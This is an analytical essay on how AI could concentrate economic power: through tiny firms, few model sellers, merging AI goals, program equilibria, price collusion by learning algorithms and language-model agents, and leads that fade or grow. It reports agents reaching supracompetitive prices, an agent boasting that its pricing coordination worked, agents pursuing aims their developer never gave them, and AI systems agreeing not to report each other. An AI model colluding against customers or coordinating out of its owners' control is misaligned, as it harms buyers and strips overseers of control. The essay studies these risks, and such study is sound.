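Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds software from written descriptions, is a popular example of the tiny AI firm. In 2025 it reportedly had annualized revenue of $100 million and 45 employees. That is about $2.2 million per employee, compared with roughly $0.3 million at Walmart. At Lovable's revenue per employee, a firm with Walmart's revenue of nearly $700 billion would need about 300,000 people, around a seventh of Walmart's workforce. A firm could therefore take over a large part of the economy while employing fewer people than the companies it replaced.

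Revenue can mislead in the other direction, because some of it pays for things the company buys from others. Lovable's product depends on AI models from outside developers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it paid them $60 million of its $100 million in revenue. Its own contribution to output would be $40 million, or about $0.9 million per employee, which is still very high. But much of the growth credited to a small startup would be growth at a few large AI developers.

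### How many companies will sell AI

If thousands of small companies rent their AI workers from the same few developers, statistics on those companies won't show most of the concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic might dominate this market, or they might face fierce competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

The argument for a few sellers is that the fixed cost of training a model limits how many there can be. With the demand curve from the mill and bakery example, customers buy Q = 12 − P units of AI work at price P, and running the model is assumed to cost nothing once a developer has trained it. Each developer decides how much computing capacity to build, and the price settles where customers buy all the capacity built. With n sellers, the price is 12/(n + 1) and each earns 144/(n + 1)² before paying for training.

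| Sellers | Price | Earnings per seller before training costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

Suppose training a competitive model costs 10, and two developers can make a profit, but with a third, all three would lose money. If the number of customers doubles, every seller's earnings double at the same price, and the market can support four developers. But if the training cost also doubles, to 20, there is room for only two again. In this example, a growing market makes room for more sellers only if it grows faster than the training cost.

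Competition could be much fiercer than the table suggests. If the developers had spare computing capacity and customers thought their models interchangeable, each would undercut the other until neither could pay for training. Google and Meta could sell AI at a loss for years because they have large advertising businesses. Customers can often switch models fairly easily because they give instructions in ordinary language. If mixed teams of models work better than copies of one, as they did in the flag-game study, many customers will want to keep buying from at least two sellers.

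Some experiments on agent teams suggest the opposite. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* found that a single GPT-5 agent reliably beat the most sophisticated teams built on the older GPT-4o, using less than half as many tokens. If organising agents into teams can't make up for an older model, customers with difficult work will pay frontier developers, and cheaper rivals will put less pressure on those developers' prices.

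Switching between AI developers may also get harder. Current agents learn little from the work they do for a customer, so the customer loses little by replacing one with a competitor's. Pathways AI describes the agent developers would like to build, one that joins an organisation, learns every day and remembers how a task went wrong 200 days ago. A company that replaced such an agent would lose everything the agent had learned, unless it could transfer that knowledge to another developer's model. Two developers might then compete fiercely for new customers while charging existing ones a great deal.

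## Coordination between AI systems with different owners

Rival companies can also stop competing without merging, if the AI systems that run them learn to act together. The argument that AI will favour large firms over markets assumed that AI systems with different owners would have reason to mislead each other. If these systems managed to cooperate anyway, the economy could come under something like a single management while firms stayed near their present size, and counting firms wouldn't reveal the change.

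### Merging goals

In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list message, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. They can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side hides information. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs. Two AI systems have the same choice, but he thought merging would suit them much better. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then hand it everything they owned and knew. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while building it.

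Suppose systems A and B both claim the same 100 units of computing power. Each wants to use it for a different purpose, and each scores the square root of the units spent on its own purpose, so extra units matter less and less. If they fight, they destroy 36 units and the winner takes the other 64. A would win 60% of the time. They could instead sign a contract that gives A 64 units and B 36. But neither trusts the other to keep it, so A spends 15 of its units on monitoring and defence, and B spends 11. If they merge, the new AI maximises

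(4/7)√x + (3/7)√(100 − x)

where x is the number of units it spends on A's purpose. The best choice is x = 64, and nobody needs guards.

| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict (average) | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Contract | 7 | 5 |
| Merged AI | 8 | 6 |

The merged AI does better than the contract only because it saves the 26 units that A and B would have spent guarding against each other. Courts already enforce contracts fairly cheaply between most companies in the same country, so those companies might gain little from merging their AIs. The gain would be much larger where no court has power over both sides, such as between states, or where neither side can see whether the other is cheating.

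A and B could also avoid a fight by drawing lots for all 100 units at the same 60:40 odds. But if A lost the draw, it could attack anyway, since it would have nothing left to lose. A jointly built AI avoids this problem because A has already handed everything over to it, including the means to attack.

A weighted average can leave one side with nothing. If each system scored one point per unit, an AI with these weights would spend all 100 units on A's purpose, and B would refuse to merge. Merging this way therefore works best for goals that a modest share of resources can largely satisfy, and the two sides still have to bargain over the weights.

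Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a single system. Systems that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noticed that this process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considered what merging would mean for people. Hanson had compared life among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need the locals to respect their property, and the locals probably will if they use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai answered that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need laws among themselves, so people couldn't rely on sharing them. If the merging stopped at two or more blocs, the blocs would still need rules, but these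 might not protect anyone else, just as the treaties European powers made with one another to divide up Africa didn't protect Africans.

### Programs that read each other

AI systems could also cooperate while staying separate, if each could read the other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how this works in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose two sellers, A and B, each set a price once. The table gives A's profit, then B's.

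| | B charges a high price | B charges a low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges a high price | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A charges a low price | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns 1 more by charging the low price, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both charge the low price and earn 1.

Now suppose each seller submits a program that can read the other's program before setting a price. Tennenholtz's program charges the high price if the other program's text is identical to its own, and the low price otherwise. If both sellers submit it, they earn 3 each. If only one does, the other faces the low price and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A seller can no longer earn 4 by cheating, because Tennenholtz's program detects the different text before it sets its price.

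Cooperation is stable here, but so are two programs that always charge the low price. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that an ordinary equilibrium survives when players submit programs that ignore each other. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what the others couldn't stop it from getting, which is 1 in this game. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, B could always charge the high price while A undercut it half the time, which would give A 3.5 on average and B 1.5. Sellers that can read each other's code can therefore enforce a deal, but they still have to agree on which one.

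Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space in either program would cut both sellers' profits from 3 to 1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a sturdier design. The program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. A seller who always undercut this program would average 1.15, compared with 3 from cooperating. But with three sellers, each simulation usually has to start two more, and the simplest version may never finish.

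Full visibility is also not enough to make behaviour predictable. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes programs that look as though they should betray each other but cooperate.

Today's AI systems are much harder to read than any of these programs. Hadfield and Koh note that a large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters and that nobody fully understands how it works. A company could confirm that its rival's model was an exact copy of its own but would learn little about either model's goals. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to judge what another program's code will do, without a formal proof. This approach may be good enough for a short pricing program, but it seems much less promising for a large model.

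A rival could also show one program and run another. Dai's proposal partly avoids this problem because both sides watch the new AI from the start. But they would have to know how to build an AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal, which is the alignment problem. If they got it wrong, both would hand everything they owned to an AI that served neither. A full merger of goals therefore probably has to wait until humans or AIs have largely solved alignment.

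### Price collusion

Sellers who meet repeatedly don't need to read each other's code to keep prices high, because they can punish each other later. Suppose the two sellers above set a price every period, and each values next period's profit at δ times this period's. Each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price from then on. Undercutting earns 4 once and 1 in every later period, compared with 3 every period for a seller who keeps the price high. Keeping the price high is more profitable if δ is above 1/3. With software that changes prices several times a day, δ is very close to 1. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never discuss it.

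Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would discover such strategies by itself. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how profitable each price will be, given recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. After each period, it moves one estimate, the one for the price it just charged, towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of its best next price.

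In Calvano and colleagues' basic market, two sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47. A single owner of both would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The algorithms couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, but they typically settled on prices substantially above the competitive level and somewhat below the single owner's. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This punishment is important evidence of collusion, because high prices alone could come from algorithms that had failed to learn. Collusion was weaker among three or four sellers but still substantial.

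The learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be centuries at one price a day, although prices began to rise much earlier. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that algorithms collude because they try too few alternatives, and that forcing them to try more lowers prices. Unsteady demand doesn't seem to prevent collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning algorithms still kept profits above the competitive level when they could see demand rise and fall.

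Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 run each of two sellers in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each period, the model received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that its competitor was an AI.

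The experiment had 21 runs with each of two prompts. With the prompt that repeated that profit was the main goal, the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. With the other, which added that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Few companies would expect a sentence like that in a prompt to affect how much their customers pay.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The model then charged substantially more. In a 2026 revision, they report that their main results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2, so the behaviour isn't limited to older models.

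### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The study therefore looked for sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors. About 20% of stations changed at least two of these habits within four weeks, mostly around the summer of 2017, according to a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) by Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study.

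Stations might have bought the software because their profits were about to change anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Stations in fully adopting markets also became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, much like the algorithms in the laboratory.

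This is fairly strong evidence that the software weakened competition, though the researchers inferred who had adopted it and never saw how it worked. Petrol is also an unusually easy market in which to collude, because German stations have to disclose their prices and the software can detect a price cut at once.

### Limits on collusion

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that earlier experiments made collusion look too easy by using nearly identical sellers. Their own experiments mostly used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied how far ahead each seller tried to maximise profit, how much information it had about its rival's past prices, and the number of sellers.

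| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

Most of these differences weaken collusion a good deal, which supports Drexler's view that collusion between AI systems is fragile. A difference in ability doesn't weaken it, because the larger model sets the price and the smaller one follows. The result for three sellers also suggests that adding one more competitor may not help.

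*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of 28 pairings of conventional learning algorithms, 25 ended near competitive prices after ten million periods. Language models varied much more. Those that set a price every period after seeing the full list of past prices kept prices high, while those that revised their pricing only every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one model kept returning to a high price while the other regularly undercut it, which could keep both prices above cost.

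A regulator who knew only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the collusion. We also can't count on sellers to choose the competitive arrangement, since they earn more from the collusive one, though asking a model for every price costs more.

Matching prices is about the simplest form of coordination, because a seller can see its rival's price and punish a cut with one of its own. A bloc that ran much of an economy would also have to agree on investment, research and who makes what. Two results show early signs of wider coordination, though neither comes close to a merger of goals. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the markets between them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated business test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to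 rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Shared suppliers

Competitors could coordinate more easily if they bought their AI from the same company. Clark and Ershov describe a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which one pricing program collects data from several competitors and helps all of them keep prices up. The German stations may have had such a hub. Harrington (2024) reports that software from a2i Systems was widely adopted there, but Assad and colleagues couldn't tell which stations used it. In the United States, tenants and other plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, claiming that its software let property owners coordinate on higher rents.

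A company that supplies language models could become a hub without intending to. If it trained new models on its customers' conversations, one seller's pricing plans might influence the advice those models gave its competitors. Fish and colleagues excluded this channel from their experiments and left open how serious it might be.

A shared supplier could also solve much of the verification problem. It knows which model and instructions each customer is using, so it could confirm to each side that the other was running the program it had shown. That would make it the trusted third party in Dai's scheme. If only two or three developers sell frontier AI, many pairs of competitors will share one. But using different developers wouldn't necessarily keep prices low, since Keppo and colleagues got almost full collusion from models of different sizes.

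### Whether owners gain or lose

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as AI systems cooperating "in an undesired manner", but people may disagree about which cooperation is undesired. When pricing agents collude, their owners profit and customers pay higher prices, so owners have little reason to stop them. The law mostly doesn't require owners to stop them either. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities look for explicit communication between companies, and that adopting pricing software independently is legal in most places even if prices then rise.

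Clark and Ershov suggest banning particular pricing rules, which they say are easier to find in software than in a manager's head. This doesn't work well for language models, whose pricing rules aren't written down. They also suggest testing the software in simulated markets before a company uses it, which is more promising, provided the test copies how the company will use the model.

AI systems that follow instructions perfectly can also leave their owners worse off. Hadfield and Koh point out that a negotiator often does better if it is less eager for a deal, and that people can choose an AI's preferences quite freely. Suppose two companies could share a gain of 100, but each gives its AI negotiator a goal that makes it refuse any share below 60. The negotiators will make no deal, and both owners will lose. A merged AI would avoid this, but only if the owners had first agreed how much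 weight to give each company's goals.

Coordination *against* owners requires AI systems with aims of their own. Two systems with different aims might still benefit from a deal, such as not reporting each other's misbehaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had organised themselves around aims that OpenAI hadn't given them, but they all belonged to one company. The pricing experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because those agents were doing what their owners had asked. Intent alignment would remove most of this danger but make collusion on the owners' behalf more reliable.

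Dai's post also describes how owners might gradually lose control. He argues that an AI its owner can shut down or change seemingly can't merge with one that nobody controls, or with one that someone else controls. If merging brings large gains, companies that keep the power to shut down their AI will miss them. Two owners could perhaps avoid this by building a joint AI that either could shut down but neither could change alone. This would be harder with a hundred owners, because any one of them could threaten to shut down the whole system.

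## Whether an early lead fades or grows

A competitor that outgrows its rivals can end up with power over all of them, even if none of them merge or collude. In the usual picture, leads fade because competitors copy the leader's ideas, which is mostly what happened with past technologies. But a few months of progress would matter much more during a takeoff than they do now, so a small head start might be enough to dominate everyone else. One prominent version of this argument contains a mistake, found by its author, that shows what determines whether a lead fades or grows.

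### The case for a decisive lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's comparison of a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to use that advantage.

His evidence is mostly military. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, so the great powers kept each other in check. But Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead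 would have been. Technology projects often have leads of that size.

A leading project can pull further ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to an earlier objection. Suppose the rest of the world makes 900 discoveries a year and publishes them all, while the leader makes 100 and keeps them secret. The leader gains 1,000 discoveries a year and everyone else gains 900, so the leader's advantage keeps growing even though it makes only a tenth of the discoveries.

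This works only if the leader can keep its discoveries secret. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak far less than a whole economy. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, since they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors or a government could support it for about five years.

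In his illustrative scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and its lead narrows to six months midway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the industrial revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so only the faster takeoffs in his range would reach the 30-year mark.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

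In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo gave a tidier version of the argument and explained that it fails because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time.

Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The lead is three years. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and closes the gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old speed. Faster progress reduces the number of years a project needs for dominance, but it shrinks the project's existing lead by the same factor.

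Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Similarly, if each project relies entirely on its own ideas, the leader's 300 secret ideas become 3,000 as everything speeds up, and it stays three years ahead. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if most of the cars' acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks a lot.

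So the outcome depends on how much of its progress the leader generates itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably generate enough of its own. A company whose AI workers had removed its coordination costs might reach that share more easily. He still expected a decisive lead to be more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying would lag behind the technology. But he accepted that his original argument was wrong, and that if many projects share in the takeoff, a strong automatic force works against any one of them dominating.

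Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could take it over from the inside, using AI to improve its lobbying and activism. If Kokotajlo is right, a lead over other companies could matter a great deal even if no company has anything close to a state's military power.

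### When growth speeds up with size

The same distinction applies to whole economies. If two economies both grow at 5% a year, the ratio between them never changes. For the larger one to pull away, it has to grow faster than the smaller one. A simple equation allows for this:

dY/dt = aY^(1+e)

Here Y is output, a sets the basic pace, and e measures how much an economy's size raises its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^e. If e is 0, every economy grows at the rate a. If e is above 0, larger economies grow faster, and each economy's growth rate rises as it expands.

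With e = 1 and a = 0.05, the growth rate is 5% times output. 1/Y then falls by 0.05 every year, so an economy that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − 0.05Y₀t) after t years. The table shows two economies with starting outputs of 1 and 0.8.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 56% | 5% | 4% |
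| 5 | 1.33 | 1 | 57% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 20% | 10% |
| 19 | 20 | 3.3 | 86% | 100% | 17% |

The leader's share rises by only four percentage points in the first ten years and by 19 points in the last four, so a clear sign of dominance would appear very late.

The follower also stays exactly five years behind. In year 5 it produces what the leader produced in year 0, and in year 15 what the leader produced in year 10. Like Kokotajlo's two cars, the economies stay the same time apart, but growth becomes so fast that five years eventually makes a sixfold difference in output.

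The equation can't hold for long after that, because it predicts infinite output for the leader in year 20. At some point the leader would run into physical limits. If both economies face the same limit, the follower reaches it a few years later and the lead disappears, unless the leader has used the lead to gain something permanent.

### The four-month lag of open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The lag seems longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months in hacking and about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

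A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model available scored 60.

Suppose a whole economy followed the leader's path four months behind. The table shows how much more the leader would produce.

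| Output doubles every | Leader's extra output |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.9% |
| 4 years | 6% |
| 1 year | 26% |
| 4 months | 100% |
| 1 month | 1,500% |

During the first one-year doubling in Christiano's test, a leader four months ahead would produce only about a quarter more than the follower, which is useful but far from enough for world domination. A four-month lead would become overwhelming only if growth got much faster still. However, an economy could lag by more than its AI models do, since a company can download a model in hours but may need years to build a factory. A military lead might also matter well before an economic one did.

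It's hard to predict whether the lag will stay at four months. If followers mostly rely on public research, Kokotajlo's correction suggests that the lag will shrink as progress speeds up. The lag could grow if the leading developers stop publishing research and stop selling access to their best models. Epoch's estimate can't include models that developers keep entirely to themselves, so it would miss the early stages of such a change.

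### Outgrowing the rest of the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, also starts from the equation above, with e = 1. Forethought argues that AGI would make growth depend on size because an economy could spend its output on making more AI workers, which would produce more output. It concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If AGI did, the leading country might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

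Trade makes it harder for a country to outgrow the rest of the world. When countries trade freely, what matters is the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output, as the United States and its allies already do. Forethought thinks that the United States could outgrow the world alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up about 73% of the total.

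Breaking off trade would do any country serious harm, though. American chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and replacing them would mean rediscovering decades of engineering. Forethought imagines a break that temporarily cuts output to a third everywhere. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Threatening a break might even win it better terms of trade. But this assumes that the break would hurt both sides equally, which a country that relies on foreign chipmaking machines can't count on.

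Forethought considers diffusion the most serious obstacle, and I see no good answer to it short of very strict controls. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly by adopting technology that others had developed. Rivals can rent a model and train their own AI on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories, but those robots would build more robots in Germany. If the government banned such sales, American companies would lose revenue and Chinese ones might take their customers.

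Blocking diffusion would therefore take a large, coordinated effort against the interests of many of the leader's own companies. It would be easier for a government that had already centralised its economy. Forethought thinks the effort is most likely to come from the United States and its allies, which would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Members of such an alliance would have to trust each other. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might prefer that nobody tries to outgrow the rest. Forethought doubts that this concern would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

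It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if that country made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. The lead might then become permanent if the country used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed 90% of the remaining energy while it was ahead would stay ahead even after its rivals caught up technologically.

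A single company would face an even harder task. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before a rival broke that monopoly, it would also need to acquire more machines and factories than everyone else combined. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of it and could double that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later became less sceptical, because a burst of progress in AI software might come first and make much faster construction possible. It still calls the outcome unlikely, because the company would have to secure its monopoly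 and quickly develop machines that can build copies of themselves, without a government stepping in.

### Feedback against diffusion

Forethought leaves open how strong diffusion would be. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) worked out how strong it would have to be for a lead to fade.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap tends to close by itself as the follower copies the leader and the leader runs out of new places to use AI. But the gaps also widen one another. Better AI is useful in more places, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware.

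Write T for the gap in AI quality and D for the gap in use. With plenty of hardware and no remaining head start from outside the model, they change each year as follows:

Change in T = βD − sT

Change in D = ρT − rD

The losses s and r measure how fast each gap closes by itself, while β and ρ measure how strongly each gap widens the other. Suppose T and D start out equal, and both s and r are 0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, both gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If β and ρ are 0.3, both gaps grow by about 10% a year. In general, the lead grows when βρ is greater than s × r. (The model measures gaps in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, a twofold lead becomes fourfold.)

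So a lead can last even if AI never improves itself and the follower copies constantly. If s is negative, the lead in quality widens by itself, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion.

When hardware is scarce, it limits how widely the leader can use AI, so a different loop takes over, in which income pays for hardware. Here μ is how strongly the income gap widens the hardware gap, and h is how fast the hardware gap closes by itself. Sytsma also separates economies by whether investment responds quickly or slowly to higher productivity, which gives four regimes.

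| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | Lead grows if βρ > s × r | Lead grows if βμ > s × (h − μ) |
| Investment responds slowly | Same condition, but incomes diverge later | Similar loop with longer delays and no simple formula |

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a physical bottleneck can make an early lead either fade or grow. All three gaps close at a rate of 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but it fades when hardware is scarce, since 0.01 is less than 0.015. If the leader spends its extra income on hardware twice as aggressively, μ rises to 0.1 and the lead grows despite the scarcity, because the follower can't afford to keep up. Slow investment, by contrast, only delays the divergence.

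Nobody knows the real values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The lead grew in about 79% of the runs. In 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on which ranges Sytsma chose. In about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500, a lead in AI quality widened by itself, and 1,942 of those runs reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) reached it. The 5% is therefore much more relevant to a reader who doubts that AI will improve itself that strongly. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which put the self-improvement loop below the runaway point in 2026, is a weak reason for doubt.

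The upper end of Sytsma's range for self-improvement also looks too high. It is based on a calculation in which automated research lets the leader's AI improve faster than the follower's by a fixed amount each year. The model instead uses this number as the rate at which the lead compounds, which produces a far larger lead over 20 years.

The model makes other simplifications that matter. It assumes that the follower gets no better at copying as the gap widens, although there would be more to copy. Sytsma notes that if the follower did get better, some of the endlessly growing leads would instead settle at a very large but fixed size. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that nobody loses control of their AI.

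### How rivals might respond

Sytsma tested two kinds of policy, each starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. One restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research. The other limited the leader's sales to other countries, so its AI gained less experience. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

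| Policy | Lead in AI quality widens by itself | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict hardware and research | 12% | 93% |
| Limit sales to other countries | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier generally worked better, and often mattered more than acting forcefully. But it's hard to see how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose the first policy unless it controlled something essential, such as chipmaking machines. A follower with that control would have most of its bargaining power at the start, when the danger was least obvious.

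Followers could also join forces. Kokotajlo doubted that they would share AI research successfully. He thought it depended on a few gifted people talking face to face, whereas an embargo only requires countries to stop trading. If computing power matters more than those few people, a coalition could pool its resources more easily. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. That is true, but it is less alarming if the members keep a real say in how they use that advantage.

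Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force. This omission matters a lot for predicting what would happen, because a nuclear-armed country that expected to become irrelevant might threaten war while it still could. The leading country would then have to choose between sharing some of its gains and risking an attack, and a much larger economy wouldn't necessarily protect it.

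## Whether governments would centralise their economies under AI

Dai's second claim in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* is that some governments will drastically reorganise their economies. If one AGI can run an economy more efficiently than many competing companies, a country could outgrow others by nationalising all its productive resources and putting copies of that AGI in charge. The AGI might be intent-aligned to a supreme leader or to a small, close-knit group. Dai thought it quite plausible that some countries would foresee this advantage and act as soon as they could. They would then outcompete any country that refused, unless it had another advantage to compensate.

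The argument about firms doesn't by itself show that governments would centralise their economies, because a few giant private companies might already have captured most of the savings from better coordination. Nationalisation would have to offer some further benefit. In the example of the mill and the bakery, a state that owned both could sell bread at cost, raising total surplus from 54 under the merged company to 72. But a government that wanted revenue would charge the same monopoly price as the merged company, so the gain depends on the government's aims.

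### What countries compete on

Shah agreed that Dai's argument should make people more worried about stable authoritarian regimes. He thought a more powerful government would be acceptable if the people still controlled it, but dangerous if it had escaped their control, perhaps by using AI propaganda to win every election.

But Shah doubted that competition would push countries towards central control, because he couldn't see what they were competing on. Inefficiency bankrupts companies, but countries usually survive it unless someone invades them. Voters might replace a government that let the economy fall behind, but then governments would be competing to please voters, which he thought probably wasn't too risky.

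Dai answered that countries ultimately compete for a say in the fate of the universe. An inefficient country wouldn't disappear, but it would control a shrinking share of the world's resources and lose bargaining power. Shah replied that this competition gives governments no feedback in the meantime. They would have to think through the long-term effects of AI, consider this argument and trust it enough to act on it. Companies don't need that foresight, because inefficient ones fail whether or not they understand why.

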